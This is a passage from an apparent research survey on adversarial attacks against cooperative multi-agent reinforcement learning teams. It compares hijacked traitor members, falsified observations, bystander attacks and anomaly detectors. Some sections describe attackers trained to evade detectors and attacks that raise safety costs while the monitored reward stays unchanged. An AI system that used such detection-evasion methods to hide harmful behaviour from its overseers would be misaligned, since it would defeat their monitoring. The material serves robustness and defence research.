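Measuring how much damage each behaviour does requires comparing the hostile member with less harmful versions of the same member, because a count would show only how often each behaviour occurs. The table gives a graded series of these comparisons for 2s3z. The first result comes from Lee and colleagues' tests with one unit disabled, and the others come from Lin and colleagues.

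| What the member does | What this step introduces | Team win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The loss of one unit | 0% |
| Stands still | A target that absorbs some enemy fire | Not measured |
| Acts at random | Accidental help and accidental disturbance | 3.40% |
| Takes the lowest-valued action | Deliberate harm, one step at a time | 1.00–1.41% |
| Follows a learned policy | Harm planned over the whole battle | 0% |

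On this map, random play alone accounts for about 84% of the reward that the team loses under the learned attacker. Taking the action with the lowest value in the unit's own network adds about 5%, and learning a policy adds the remaining 11%.

Even that last 11% may come from the attacker's absence rather than from misleading its teammates. A unit that acts at random still shoots at the enemy now and then and draws some fire. An attacker that hides does neither until the battle is nearly over, so it can hurt its team more than a random unit does. The win rates fit this explanation, since the teams with a missing unit did no better than the team with a random one, although different groups trained them.

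An agent that stops acting can do more damage than the loss of its own contribution. Zhao and colleagues show this with two agents that must press two buttons on a ten-by-ten grid within 20 steps. Each agent sees only its own location, so neither can mislead the other. Agents trained with QMIX each learned to press the nearer button. When one broke down and stood still, the other pressed its own button and then wandered without trying the second button. An agent trained with occasional breakdowns pressed both buttons.

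When a team loses a member, it loses some of its ability, and the remaining members may also fail to adapt. A hostile member can exploit this failure to adapt just by staying away.

CuDA2 avoids some of this confusion because the traitors join a complete team. They reduced the win rate by more than stationary newcomers did, so some of the damage must come from their actions. This is better evidence of active harm than any of the results on 2s3z.

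### Ten marines against eleven

Guo and colleagues blame the traitor for the defeats on 11m because ten marines trained as a team of ten usually beat eleven enemies. However, the ten loyal marines on 11m had trained in a team of eleven.

MARLSafe's casualty figures allow a closer test. Without an attack, the QMIX team lost an average of 2.00 of its eleven marines while killing all eleven enemies, and the MAPPO team lost 2.81. For the QMIX team, the square law gives

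q × 11² − 11² = q × 9²

so q is about 3.0. The same calculation can be made for the ten loyal marines in the battles they lost, from the number of enemies they killed.

| Team | Marine's effectiveness without an attack | Loyal marine's effectiveness with a traitor |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| MAPPO | 2.2 | 1.0 |

If the ten loyal marines had fought as well as before, they would have won with about seven or eight survivors, so losing one marine's firepower can't explain the defeats. The estimate is crude, because it applies the law to averages and assumes that every marine is always in range, but the drop from that result to defeat is large. The argument holds on this point, because the loyal marines fought much worse than they could have.

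But this does not show that the traitor made them fight worse, because they may have depended on habits that work only with eleven marines. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, ordinary teams on 8m won 13.3% of their battles with one marine missing. A team with that win rate would win two or fewer battles out of 32 about 18% of the time. The QMIX team with a traitor may therefore have won only two battles simply because it was one marine short.

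The MAPPO team's zero wins are harder to explain this way, since a team with a 13.3% win rate would lose all 32 battles only about 1% of the time. However, the 13.3% comes from QMIX teams on another map, and the right figure for 11m may be higher because ten marines against eleven are at a slightly smaller disadvantage than seven against eight.

The four-against-three battle in the Byzantine paper has the same weakness, because the three loyal marines had trained in a team of four.

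### An experiment to separate the causes

To settle the question, researchers could take the frozen eleven-marine team and change only what the eleventh marine does:

1. It is absent from the start.
2. It stands still.
3. It walks to the traitor's usual hiding place and stays there.
4. It acts at random.
5. It takes the lowest-valued action at every step.
6. It follows the traitor's learned policy.
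7. It follows the learned policy, but the other marines receive the observations they would get if it were dead.

If the team still wins most battles without the marine, Guo and colleagues are right that the traitor actively causes the defeat. If the team loses about as often as it does with the traitor, hiding is enough to explain the result. Comparing the last two conditions would show how much of the traitor's effect comes from its teammates seeing it, since it could still collide with them in both. Gleave and colleagues used a similar test when they hid the blocker's movements from the runner.

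Researchers would need roughly 300 battles per condition, rather than 32, to reliably distinguish a true win rate of 6% from one of 13%.

Researchers should also repeat the experiment on maps where a team can still win after losing a member. Zhao and colleagues designed two, one with eight Marines against five Zealots, and another with eight Stalkers against three Stalkers and five Zealots. The experiment would still need a condition in which the member is absent, because Stalkers trained with QMIX on the second map learned only to keep attacking, which works with a full team but can fail when members break down.

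Another good candidate is 1c3s5z, where ordinary teams usually won with a random unit missing but rarely won with a hostile unit. A proper comparison would test the same trained team twice, once with a unit removed and once with the attacker controlling that unit.

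## What it means for an attack to look plausible

A Stalker that hides until its teammates are dead uses only ordinary move commands, but anyone watching the battle would see that something was wrong. Whether its behaviour is plausible depends on whether the word means physically possible, statistically normal, rational or limited in harm.

### Four constraints

An action is physically possible if the member's body can carry it out in the current situation. The hiding Stalker passes this test.

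Behaviour is statistically normal if the member chooses its actions with roughly the same probabilities as its trained policy would after the same history. An exact version of this test sets a maximum distance between the two action distributions. The hiding Stalker fails this test. A properly working member passes by definition, even if it was trained so poorly that its policy is not the best choice with any partner.

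A policy is rational if it earns the member the highest possible return with at least one set of partners:

πₖ ∈ BR(π′₋ₖ) for some π′₋ₖ

The best response (BR) to a given group of partners is the set of policies that maximise a team member's own return with them. A cook who always walks counterclockwise round a kitchen can be rational, because a partner who does the same would work well with that cook. But the cook would look abnormal in a team that has always walked clockwise.

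The simplest limit on harm is a maximum fall in the team's return. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) instead limits only the harm that no partner could avoid. In the situations the team reaches, the best possible partner must still be able to earn at least a set amount on average. A teammate can meet this requirement and still ruin its current partner's score, as long as a better partner could have earned that amount.

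Requiring a policy to be rational in this sense does not necessarily limit the harm it can do. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that cooks well but stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. The robot can be an ideal teammate for a partner who keeps away, but once it has stopped, no partner can finish a dish.

An action can also be irrational while doing little unavoidable harm. In an example from *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025), an action earns 0.9 with the right partner, which keeps the unavoidable harm small, but it is irrational because another action earns more with every partner.

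### Adversarial minority influence

Li and colleagues write in the minority-influence paper that their attacker learns "physically plausible actions". This is accurate, and their experiment with ten wheeled robots is good evidence, because the learned policy drove a real machine. They contrast their attack with ones that alter a vehicle's camera image pixel by pixel at every step, which would be very hard to do in practice.

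The method does not enforce the other three constraints. Neither the attacker's reward for harm nor its influence bonus depends on how its actions compare with those of a normal member, so the attacker is not penalised for odd behaviour. The reward also does not limit the harm or require the attacker's policy to suit any partner. An attacker might still satisfy one of these constraints by chance, but the attackers in the published examples drove away from a gathering or walked up to the enemy to be killed.

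### The objection from self-sabotage

Lauffer and colleagues object to training an adversary to minimise a shared reward, because the adversary can refuse to cooperate or spoil the task, which reveals little about its partner's weaknesses. They call this self-sabotage, meaning that the training objective makes an agent act against its own interest in the underlying game.

Their example is a one-step game of the following kind. Both players receive the number in the cell.

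| | Adversary plays C | Adversary plays D | Adversary plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Victim plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary that minimises the reward always plays E. The victim then gets −1 whatever it does, so it can't learn to do better. A rational adversary never plays E, because another action always earns more. If the victim always plays A, this adversary plays D, which is the best response to a partner who plays B. The victim gets 0 and can improve by playing B more often. In the only equilibrium, the victim plays A and B equally often, which guarantees it an average reward of 0.5 against any rational partner.

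Wang and colleagues make the difference precise with cooperative regret, which is the return that the best possible partner would get with a given member minus the return that the actual partner gets. If the victim plays A, its regret against E is 0 even though E does more damage, because no choice would have earned more than −1. Its regret against D is 1, which shows that playing A was a mistake.

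The same idea divides the damage in a larger team into two parts:

total loss = unavoidable loss + regret

Suppose a team normally earns a reward of 20, earns 9 when an attacker controls one member, and could earn 15 with that member if the others responded as well as possible. Of the total loss of 11, 5 is unavoidable and 6 is due to the others' poor response. The StarCraft attack experiments generally report only the total loss. Researchers could estimate the two parts by freezing the trained attacker and training new teammates to play with it.

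### Keeping the adversary rational

Lauffer and colleagues' method, rational policy gradient, adds a helper agent called a manipulator. The adversary trains only to maximise its own reward, in a separate copy of the game where the manipulator is its partner. The manipulator tries to behave so that the adversary learns habits that fail with the real victim. To test a fixed victim, the algorithm repeats four steps:

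1. The adversary plays with the manipulator and takes a trial learning step towards a higher reward.
2. The updated adversary plays with the victim.
3. The manipulator adjusts its policy to make the victim's reward in step 2 lower.
4. The adversary goes back to its earlier policy and takes a real learning step with the adjusted manipulator.

If θ stands for the adversary's network weights and φ for the manipulator's, the trial step and the manipulator's adjustment are

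θ′ = θ + α ∇_θ U(θ, φ)

φ ← φ − β ∇_φ U_victim(θ′)

where U is the reward with the manipulator, U_victim is the reward with the victim, and α and β set the step sizes. The manipulator affects the victim's reward only through what the adversary learns, so the second line requires differentiating through the first. Estimates of such gradients are noisy, and training needs large batches of games.

In the example game, a manipulator that plays B teaches the adversary to play D, which then fails with a victim that plays A. The manipulator can't teach the adversary to play E, because playing E earns less than playing C or D whatever the manipulator does.

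The adversary also trains a little with the victim, so that it does not fail merely because the victim is unfamiliar. If this training has too much weight, the manipulator loses its influence.

Taken literally, the definition of rationality allows even sabotage to count as rational. If a partner permanently blocks the only plate dispenser in a kitchen, nobody can deliver a dish. Every policy then earns zero with that partner, so every policy, including sabotage, is a best response to it. The training method makes this less of a problem, because a partner who makes all actions equally useless gives the adversary nothing to learn from. However, Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that their training always produces rational policies.

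### What rational adversaries found

Lauffer and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked, where two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a small kitchen. One victim earned 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a rational adversary. The victim had learned to expect both cooks to move clockwise around the kitchen, but the adversary moved counterclockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way.

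The same kitchen also provides evidence of deliberate blocking. Two earlier methods train several teams to score well on their own but badly when their members are mixed. Agents trained this way scored 240 and 220 with their own teammates but only 1.25 and 2 in mixed pairs, because they stood in front of the plate dispenser to stop their partners from finishing a dish. With the rationality constraint added, mixed pairs also scored 240. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen has very little room for truly incompatible strategies. This seems too strong given their own counterclockwise cook, unless it applies only to agents that have learned to adapt.

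They also used a coin game in which two agents each collect red or green coins and earn a reward of 1 if they then present the same colour. In this version, neither agent could see the other's position. The table gives the average reward of three victims at the end of their own training and against three kinds of adversary.

| How the victim was trained | Reward in training | Unconstrained adversary | Rational adversary minimising reward | Rational adversary maximising regret |
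|---|---|---|---|---|
| With copies of itself | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against a rational adversary minimising reward | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a rational adversary maximising regret | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The unconstrained adversary collected no coins, so every victim scored zero and the attack could not show which was more robust. The regret-maximising adversary revealed clear differences in robustness. But the other rational adversary barely harmed the victim trained with copies of itself, even though that victim had a serious weakness, so surviving one rational adversary is weak evidence of robustness.

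### Why a hijacker need not be rational

An attacker who has taken over a robot has no stake in the team's reward, so has no reason to act rationally. In the coin game, a self-trained victim tested only against the reward-minimising rational adversary would appear to keep nearly all its reward, but a hijacker could reduce that reward to zero by doing nothing useful.

An unconstrained attack estimates how much a team can lose if someone takes over a member, so an operator worried about intruders needs this test. A developer whose robots will work with other companies' robots needs the test with a rational adversary, which looks for reasonable partners the team can't work with.

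The objection is also weaker for larger teams. Lauffer and colleagues ran their experiments with two players, where one can often make the task impossible for the other. In a larger team, even a member that just withdraws can expose a weakness that training can correct. For example, the team that Lee and colleagues trained under attack learned to win most of its 2s3z battles with one unit missing.

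### Sabotage in ROTATE

Wang and colleagues show that sabotage can also appear when the objective is to maximise regret instead of minimising reward. ROTATE trains an agent to work with unfamiliar partners by generating teammates that the agent handles badly. In one of their examples, a teammate chooses between X, which earns 5 with any partner, and Y, which earns 1 or 0 depending on the partner's choice. X can never cause regret because the partner's choice doesn't affect the reward, so a teammate that maximises regret chooses Y, although everyone would do better with X.

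In one five-round game, each player chooses heads, tails or sabotage in each round. If either player chooses sabotage, the game ends with a reward of −1. Teammates trained to maximise regret measured only from the start of the game chose sabotage with a probability near 1 in more than a third of the 341 possible situations. Such a teammate can cooperate in the situations that its ideal partner would reach and sabotage the game everywhere else.

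ROTATE's objective measures regret from the situations that arise during play and adds a reward for how much the best possible partner could still earn from them. With this objective, the probability of sabotage was near zero in every situation. Adding the same kind of reward only at the start of the game left the average probability of sabotage at 0.21, even at the highest weight tested.

Sabotage is unusually easy in this game because it is one of only three actions. In the cooking and foraging tasks, Wang and colleagues judge that the simpler limit was enough to reduce sabotage. Their results support Lauffer and colleagues' point that an adversarial objective meant to find weaknesses in cooperation needs an explicit constraint.

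### Noticing a hostile member

Teammates can test for statistical normality while they work. Kazari, Shereen and Dán, in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), give each agent a neural network that predicts a teammate's next action from the agent's own observations. The networks learn from 20,000 episodes of normal play. At each step, the agent compares the predicted probability p(a) of the action the teammate took with that of the most likely action:

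z = log( p(a) / max p )

Suppose the network gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The teammate scores 0 for taking the first action, −0.69 for the second and −1.79 for the third. If all actions are equally likely, every choice scores 0, so the detector doesn't penalise a teammate for acting unpredictably in situations where normal teammates do too. The agent averages the scores over time and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold.

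Kazari and colleagues measured the detector's performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it rates a random attacked episode as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Against an attacker trained only to minimise the team's reward, the AUC was 1 on the StarCraft maps 2s3z and MMM, 0.980 in a chasing game and 0.979 in level-based foraging. On MMM, where battles can last 150 steps, the detector flagged the attack in fewer than ten steps on average, with almost no false alarms. The researchers did not test adversarial minority influence, but it would probably be about as easy to detect, because its reward does not penalise odd behaviour either.

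The detector in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) predicts a normal distribution over a teammate's next continuous action. If the prediction is right and the action has d components, the score has a mean of −d/2 and a variance of d/2 in every situation. The detector can therefore add up deviations from a known average. With four components, the mean is −2 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. A single score of −4 could easily be chance, but a long run of them is strong evidence that the teammate's policy has changed.

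Kazari and colleagues also trained attackers that had to balance doing damage against looking normal. The table compares the less damaging of two such attackers with the unrestricted one.

| Task | Team reward without attack | Unrestricted attacker: reward (AUC) | Restrained attacker: reward (AUC) | Damage given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | −12.7 | −107.6 (0.996) | −89.6 (0.954) | 19% |
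| Tag | 101.8 | 64.9 (0.993) | 69.2 (0.968) | 12% |
| World Comm | 37.6 | 26.7 (0.995) | 30.1 (0.912) | 31% |
| Pistonball | 228.6 | 83.1 (0.999) | 139.3 (0.876) | 39% |

The restrained attackers did 12% to 39% less damage than unrestricted ones, and the detector still recognised most of them. This trade-off between damage and detection did not hold in the 2023 foraging test, where one attacker did as much damage as the unrestricted one but the detector caught it only about 20% of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the agents' observations may have had too little in common, or that the task may require such exact cooperation that a small change does a lot of damage.

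Statistical normality is also a poor guide to harm. In Pistonball, a team member acting at random reduced the team's reward by only 12%, but the detector detected it almost perfectly (AUC 0.997). In World Comm, random actions reduced the reward by 19%, about two-thirds of the reduction the unrestricted attacker caused, yet the AUC was only 0.677. Kazari and colleagues call that loss negligible, which seems too generous. A detector of this kind would probably also flag a harmless newcomer with unfamiliar habits, such as the counterclockwise cook.

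A hostile agent can also make its teammates behave strangely, which makes it harder to identify. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-agent navigation task in which an attack on agent 3 began at step 5, but agent 1 triggered the first alarm at step 7. The paper's method looks for the agent whose policy first becomes unusually sensitive to small changes in its observations, then uses the team's learned value functions to trace which other agent's actions could have caused the problem.

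The method identified the attacked agent in 88.2% to 99.4% of episodes across navigation tasks and a small StarCraft battle. It needs access to the agents' networks, so it suits an engineer investigating a failure better than a robot watching its teammates. It also assumes that each failure has a single source, which would be false if an attacker controlled several agents.

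## Controlling actions compared with falsifying observations

An agent that sees a teammate behave oddly can't tell from the actions alone whether an attacker chose them or the teammate's own policy chose them in response to false observations. In the StarCraft tests by Lin and colleagues, a Stalker with falsified observations hid from the fight much as a directly controlled one did. But the two attacks require different access, and controlling actions directly can in principle do more harm.

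### Why control is at least as harmful

Suppose an attacker falsifies what member k perceives, so that its true history h becomes a false history h̃. The member applies its frozen policy to the false history, and its behaviour in the real situation is

π̃ₖ(a | h) = πₖ(a | h̃)

This is just another policy, and an attacker who controlled the member's actions could follow it too. Let Π be the set of all policies that member k could follow and Π_obs the set that false observations can produce. Since Π_obs is part of Π,

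min J over Π ≤ min J over Π_obs

An attacker who controls a member's actions can therefore do at least as much harm as one who can only falsify its observations. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, describe false observations this way for a single agent that sees the full state. The same reasoning holds for one member of a team with frozen policies, because the other members then count as part of the environment.

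How much more harm an attacker can do by controlling a teammate's actions than by falsifying its observations depends on the teammate's network. False observations can only produce actions that the network would output for some input the attacker can create. If a Stalker's network outputs "shoot" for every input close to the true one, small changes to its observations will never make it retreat, but an attacker who controls its actions can.

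The argument compares the best possible attackers. In an experiment, a well-trained observation attacker can still beat a poorly trained controlled member.

### Both attackers need the same information

The policies in Π depend only on what member k observes. If the observation attacker sees more than member k does, the false history can carry some of the extra information, and the resulting behaviour may lie outside Π.

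Suppose two robots work in a warehouse. In each round, a parcel lies in the left or the right room with equal probability. Robot B knows where the parcel is and fetches it for a team reward of 1, unless robot A is blocking that room's doorway. Robot A can't see the parcel. It waits in the corridor while a lamp is off, but goes to the left doorway if the lamp turns green and to the right doorway if it turns red. The lamp is normally off, in which case the team earns 1 per round.

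| What the attacker does | Team reward if the attacker sees only what robot A sees | Team reward if the attacker also sees the parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Controls robot A | 0.5 | 0 |
| Falsifies the lamp | 0.5 | 0 |

An attacker who doesn't know where the parcel is can only guess which doorway to block, whether they control a robot or falsify the lamp. An attacker who sees the parcel and falsifies the lamp always blocks the right doorway, so they do more harm than one who controls a robot and sees only what it sees. The advantage comes entirely from the extra information, because controlling the robot does just as much harm once the attacker knows where the parcel is.

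This condition matters when comparing published attacks. Lin and colleagues' comparison meets it because they chose the harmful actions from the attacked unit's own observations. Many controlled members also act only on their own observation history. In Li and colleagues' Byzantine model, for example, the hostile member acts at the same time as the others, so it can't react to what they are about to do.

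Sun and Wang give their attackers more information by letting them know the team's plan before they act. In the matching game described earlier, where the other member chooses left nine times in ten, an ordinary controlled member can reduce the average reward to 0.1. An attacker who saw the plan first could reduce the reward to 0 by always choosing the opposite side.

### Several agents, or only partial control

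The argument no longer applies if one attacker falsifies several agents' observations and the other controls only one agent's actions. If three robots each deliver a parcel and can't get in each other's way, controlling one robot prevents one delivery, while misleading all three could prevent every delivery. A fair comparison would let the attacker who controls actions control all three robots and combine their observations, because an attacker who falsifies several agents' observations centrally can coordinate the errors.

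The argument also assumes that the attacker fully controls the agent's actions. An attacker who can only change those actions slightly may do less harm than one who slightly changes the agent's observations, since a small change in input can make a network switch to a very different action. *SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) tested both kinds of change on teams that chase prey in a simple simulator, altering each number in an observation by up to 0.02 or each number in an action by up to 0.05.

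Action changes did more damage than observation changes in nine of 12 combinations of team, training algorithm and number of attacked agents, and less in the other three, though most of the differences were small enough to be chance. Combining the two did the most damage in ten of the 12, but never lowered the reward by more than 9.9%. In a separate test on one team, observation changes of 0.04 did about as much damage as action changes of 0.08. Those sizes are hard to compare because each agent in that team observes 16 numbers, while its action consists of only two.

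### The two-step attack

Lin and colleagues wanted to do the damage of a controlled member by changing only what one member perceives. Their attack has two steps:

1. Learn a harmful policy for the unit by training on the reversed team reward, as for direct control.
2. At each moment of the battle, change the unit's observation until its own network chooses the harmful action.

The first step needs only black-box access. The second uses the network's gradients, which show how each action's value changes with each input feature. Changing a single feature often moved the values of all the actions in the same direction. For example, a change in the unit's own health affects how well the battle is likely to go whatever the unit does next. The attack therefore changes two features at a time, choosing the pair that best raises the value of the harmful action while lowering the values of the others.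 It begins with small changes and tries larger ones if the network still doesn't choose the harmful action.

Some harmful actions are very hard to induce by falsifying observations because the network assigns them much lower values than its highest-valued action. When the researchers kept the changes small, the team still won 83% of its games if the learned harmful policy chose the target actions, but only 2% if the target was always the unit's lowest-valued action. They therefore retrained the harmful policy with a penalty on the gap in value between its chosen action and the unit's highest-valued action, so that it would favor harmful actions that are easier to induce.

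With this version, the attack lowered the team's reward on 2s3z by 10.62 points, compared with 10.65 when the same policy controlled the Stalker directly. The team won no games in either case. The difference of 0.03 is negligible, particularly since the observation attack was tested on 100 games per setting and direct control on 500.

The changes to the observation added up to 8.33 on average, over 96 features that each range from −1 to 1. That total could come from changing every feature by about 0.09 or from moving four features across their full range, and the method does concentrate its changes on a few features. Whether someone checking the sensor data would notice depends on which features changed and how. Some features, such as whether an enemy is visible, can take only certain values in the real game. Lin and colleagues treated all the features as continuous, although leaving the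 discrete ones unchanged made no major difference.

This is good evidence that falsified observations can reproduce a learned hostile policy almost perfectly, but weaker evidence that they would match direct control elsewhere, because 2s3z is easy for the attacker. Ordinary teams lost every battle there with one unit missing, so the attacker may only need to make the Stalker leave. A map where the attacker has to mislead the other units with well-timed moves would be a harder test.

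### The MARLSafe state test

MARLSafe, the test suite by Guo and colleagues, seems to show a large gap between the two attacks. Its state test changes an observation o in a single step:

õ = o − 0.05 · sign(∇ₒ Q(o, a\*))

Here a\* is the action the agent would normally choose, and Q is the score the agent's network computes for that action. The gradient shows whether raising each number in the observation would raise or lower the score, and the attack moves every number by 0.05 in the direction that lowers the score.

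| Battle and algorithm | Win rate without attack | Win rate with perturbed observations | Win rate with a traitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z, QMIX | 96.88% | 9.38% | 0% |
| 2s3z, MAPPO | 100% | 65.62% | 0% |
| 11m, QMIX | 100% | 0% | 6.25% |
| 11m, MAPPO | 100% | 31.25% | 0% |

MAPPO teams still won many battles with perturbed observations but none with a traitor. The QMIX team on 11m did slightly worse with perturbed observations than with a traitor, by two games out of 32. Its average reward was almost the same under both attacks (9.76 and 9.88).

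These results can't show how much more harmful it is to control actions than to falsify observations, because the tests differ in several other ways. The traitor can take any available action, while the state test is limited to changes of 0.05 per feature. If the observations on 2s3z have 96 features, as in Lin and colleagues' version, those changes total at most 4.8 per step, a little over half the average total in the two-step attack.

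The state test is also untargeted. It pushes the agent away from its best action without steering it towards a particular bad one, whereas the traitor learned a plan for the whole battle. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that untargeted attacks tend to produce a suboptimal action rather than the worst one. For example, a marine might shoot at its second choice of enemy, in which case it is still fighting. Lin and colleagues found the same weakness on 2s3z, where an untargeted attack of this kind left the team with a win rate of 28.7%, compared with 3.4% when the Stalker acted at random.

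The number of attacked agents may differ too. MARLSafe has one traitor, but Guo and colleagues do not specify how many agents' observations the state test perturbs. If it perturbs all of them, the argument that controlling an agent's actions is at least as harmful as falsifying its observations doesn't apply to this comparison.

The state test suggests that MAPPO teams resist small observation changes better than QMIX teams. Guo and colleagues think the difference comes from the central network used in training, since the agents' own networks have the same structure. Andam and colleagues later found a similar pattern in StarCraft, where one of their observation attacks hurt QMIX teams more than MAPPO teams when the changes were large. In level-based foraging, however, the two algorithms did about equally badly. MAPPO's advantage also doesn't extend to teams with a traitor.

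### Misleading teammates with true observations

*Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, McCalmon et al., 2022) studies a case between controlling actions and falsifying observations. The attacker controls one agent's actions and uses them to change what its teammates see. The teammates observe real events, but ones that their networks handle badly. Adversarial minority influence also uses a controlled agent's actions to change what teammates see.

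The paper's abstract describes luring the compromised agent into following a hostile policy. In the experiments, though, the attacker controls the agent directly by intercepting and replacing its chosen actions. Liu and colleagues argue that controlling actions is more realistic than falsifying camera images, because another driver can't make a building disappear from a car's view but can drive in a misleading way.

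They compared four ways of choosing when and how to interfere:

- **Random timing:** replace the agent's action at randomly chosen steps.
- **Strategic timing:** replace it when the agent strongly prefers one action over the others.
- **Counterfactual:** learn actions that make the teammates' behaviour differ most from what it would otherwise have been.
- **Zero-sum:** learn actions that minimise the team's reward.

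Each attack had a version in which the attacker fully knew the team's policies and the environment, and a black-box version in which the attacker built its own models from recordings of the team's behavior. The table shows the win rates of QMIX teams on 3m when the attacker replaced one marine's actions in a quarter of the steps. Without an attack, these teams won 95.5% of their battles.

| Attack | Full knowledge | Black-box |
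|---|---|---|
| Random timing | 32% | 47.5% |
| Strategic timing | 18% | 13.5% |
| Counterfactual | 19% | 13.5% |
| Zero-sum | 21% | 52.8% |

Random interference should need little knowledge of the team, yet its two results differ by more than 15 points. This suggests that results vary a lot between runs, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. When the attacker replaced every action, all four attacks, including the random one, reduced the win rate to 0%.

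The counterfactual attack is the best test of whether misleading teammates adds to the damage. In one task, three agents had to occupy three landmarks, and without an attack they occupied 1.61 on average. When an attacker with full knowledge interfered in a quarter of the steps, the counterfactual attack reduced this to 1.01, compared with 1.31 for random timing. When the attacker interfered in every step, the results were nearly the same, at 0.49 and 0.50 respectively. Misleading teammates therefore seems most useful to an attacker who can interfere only occasionally.

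In one replay from this task, the compromised agent left its landmark just as a teammate was arriving at another. The teammate then stood between the two empty landmarks for the rest of the episode, even though its observations were accurate throughout.

In a second task, two agents had to stay near a target while hiding its location from an opponent. When the attacker interfered all the time, the counterfactual attack with full knowledge did less damage than random actions, so changing teammates' behavior does not necessarily make them fail. The counterfactual attack raised the agents' average distance from the target from 0.16 to 0.43, while random actions raised it to 0.54.

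### Observation attacks with little knowledge

Both the two-step attack and the MARLSafe state test use the agents' network weights. Andam and colleagues tested attacks that don't need these weights on 22 tasks, including foraging, warehouse robots and StarCraft. Their attackers also don't know the agents' actions or rewards and can't train in the team's environment.

The Misalign attack requires the attacker to read the agents' observations as well as change them. It trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, then searches for small changes to the observations that make the predictions as wrong as possible. This is meant to stop the agents from cooperating by making them see the same situation differently. For example, two marines might disagree about which enemy is weakest and divide their fire. As few as 1,000 steps of recorded observations were enough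 to train the network.

The other attack, Hadamard, has no access to the observations. It adds a fixed pattern of positive and negative changes to each agent's observation, with the patterns at right angles to each other. For two agents that each observe two numbers, the patterns could be (ε, ε) and (ε, −ε).

In six of the ten foraging tasks, at least one of these attacks matched or beat an attack that learned to imitate the team's policy. On 10m_vs_11m, Misalign performed nearly as well as an attacker with full access to the network. Hadamard was less reliable in StarCraft, where it barely improved on random noise in three of the six battles. The attacks could also delay the team without stopping it. In one foraging task, Misalign lengthened episodes by up to 285% at the largest changes tested.

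By default, these attacks change every agent's observation. Misalign stayed strong when it targeted at least half of the agents, but it does not replace controlling a single member of a large team. Andam and colleagues did not test direct control on the same tasks, so their results show how little an observation attacker needs to know, but not whether direct control would have done more harm.

### Raising the safety cost while keeping the reward

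Zhu and colleagues tried to raise a team's cost of unsafe behaviour rather than lower its reward. They used the same two-step plan as Lin and colleagues, first choosing target actions that raise this cost and then changing the attacked agents' observations until those agents' actions came close to the targets.

In a simulated task where six agents control robotic hands, a team trained with a safety-limited version of MAPPO had a cost of 0 and a reward of 618.7 before the attack. Perturbing three agents' observations raised the cost to 21.4, but the reward was 626.6, so anyone monitoring only the reward would have missed the attack. Random perturbations of the same size left the cost at 0.

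*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) gives one reason why reward and cost can rise together. If unsafe behaviour would earn a single agent more reward, its best policy operates right at the safety limit, so a small perturbation makes it exceed that limit. This explanation may not fit this team, which had no cost before the attack.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that the extra cost at a single step has an upper limit that grows with the square of the number of attacked agents. The measured costs for one, two and three agents were 8.3, 10.7 and 21.4, so they grew much more slowly than the limit.

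One attack that falsifies observations is presented as requiring less intervention than direct control, because it makes only small changes to sensor data. But it needs the team's policies, its value networks and the full state of the environment. An attacker who controlled the same agents with the same information could raise the cost at least as much, but a controlled agent that saw only its own observations might not.

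### Attacks through a neutral bystander

An attacker may not need to control a team member or have access to anyone's sensors. The neutral bystanders that Peng and colleagues studied in October 2025 influence a team by moving around in the same environment. They also reduced the win rate of a lone marine fighting one enemy from 100% to 4%, and of a single Colossus fighting 30 Zerglings from 100% to 10%.

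The argument about control and observations can't be used to rank this attack, because a bystander adds a body to the environment. The bystander can block a path or draw attention, which falsified observations can't do, but it can show the team only things that are physically possible.

Peng and colleagues object that, with adversarial minority influence, it is unclear whether teams fail because of the attacker's influence or because they have lost an ally. They found that teams were much more likely to fail when even one member acted at random. Their own attack avoids this problem because the team keeps all its members.

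They also consider their attack more practical, because hacking into someone else's vehicle is difficult, whereas anyone can drive on a public road. This argument is strong for open environments but not for a closed warehouse. The attacker still needs a simulator containing the trained team.

The table compares the main attacks by the access they require and the damage they cause. The damage figures come from different teams and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the attacks by strength.

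| Attack | Access needed | Damage shown | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control (Lin and colleagues) | One member's actions and a simulator with the frozen team | Win rate on 2s3z fell from 99.8% to 0% | Uses only ordinary actions, but requires a hijacked member |
| Two-step observation attack (Lin and colleagues) | One member's observations and network weights, plus the simulator | Reward on 2s3z fell by 10.62 and the win rate to 0% | Requires inside knowledge, and the false observations may be physically impossible |
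| MARLSafe state test (Guo and colleagues) | Observations and network weights | MAPPO's win rate fell to 65.62% on 2s3z and 31.25% on 11m | Changes are small, but the attacker must know the weights |
| Misleading through true observations (Liu and colleagues) | One member's actions, plus recordings of the team for the black-box version | Win rate on 3m fell from 95.5% to 0% | Teammates see only real events, but the attacker must intercept commands |
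| Black-box observation attacks (Andam and colleagues) | Observations of many or all agents, but no weights | Foraging episodes lasted up to 285% longer | Requires little knowledge but access to many sensors |
| Attack on safety costs (Zhu and colleagues) | Some agents' observations, all policies and value networks, and the full state | Safety cost rose from 0 to 21.4 with no loss of reward | Resembles small sensor errors, but requires extensive inside knowledge |
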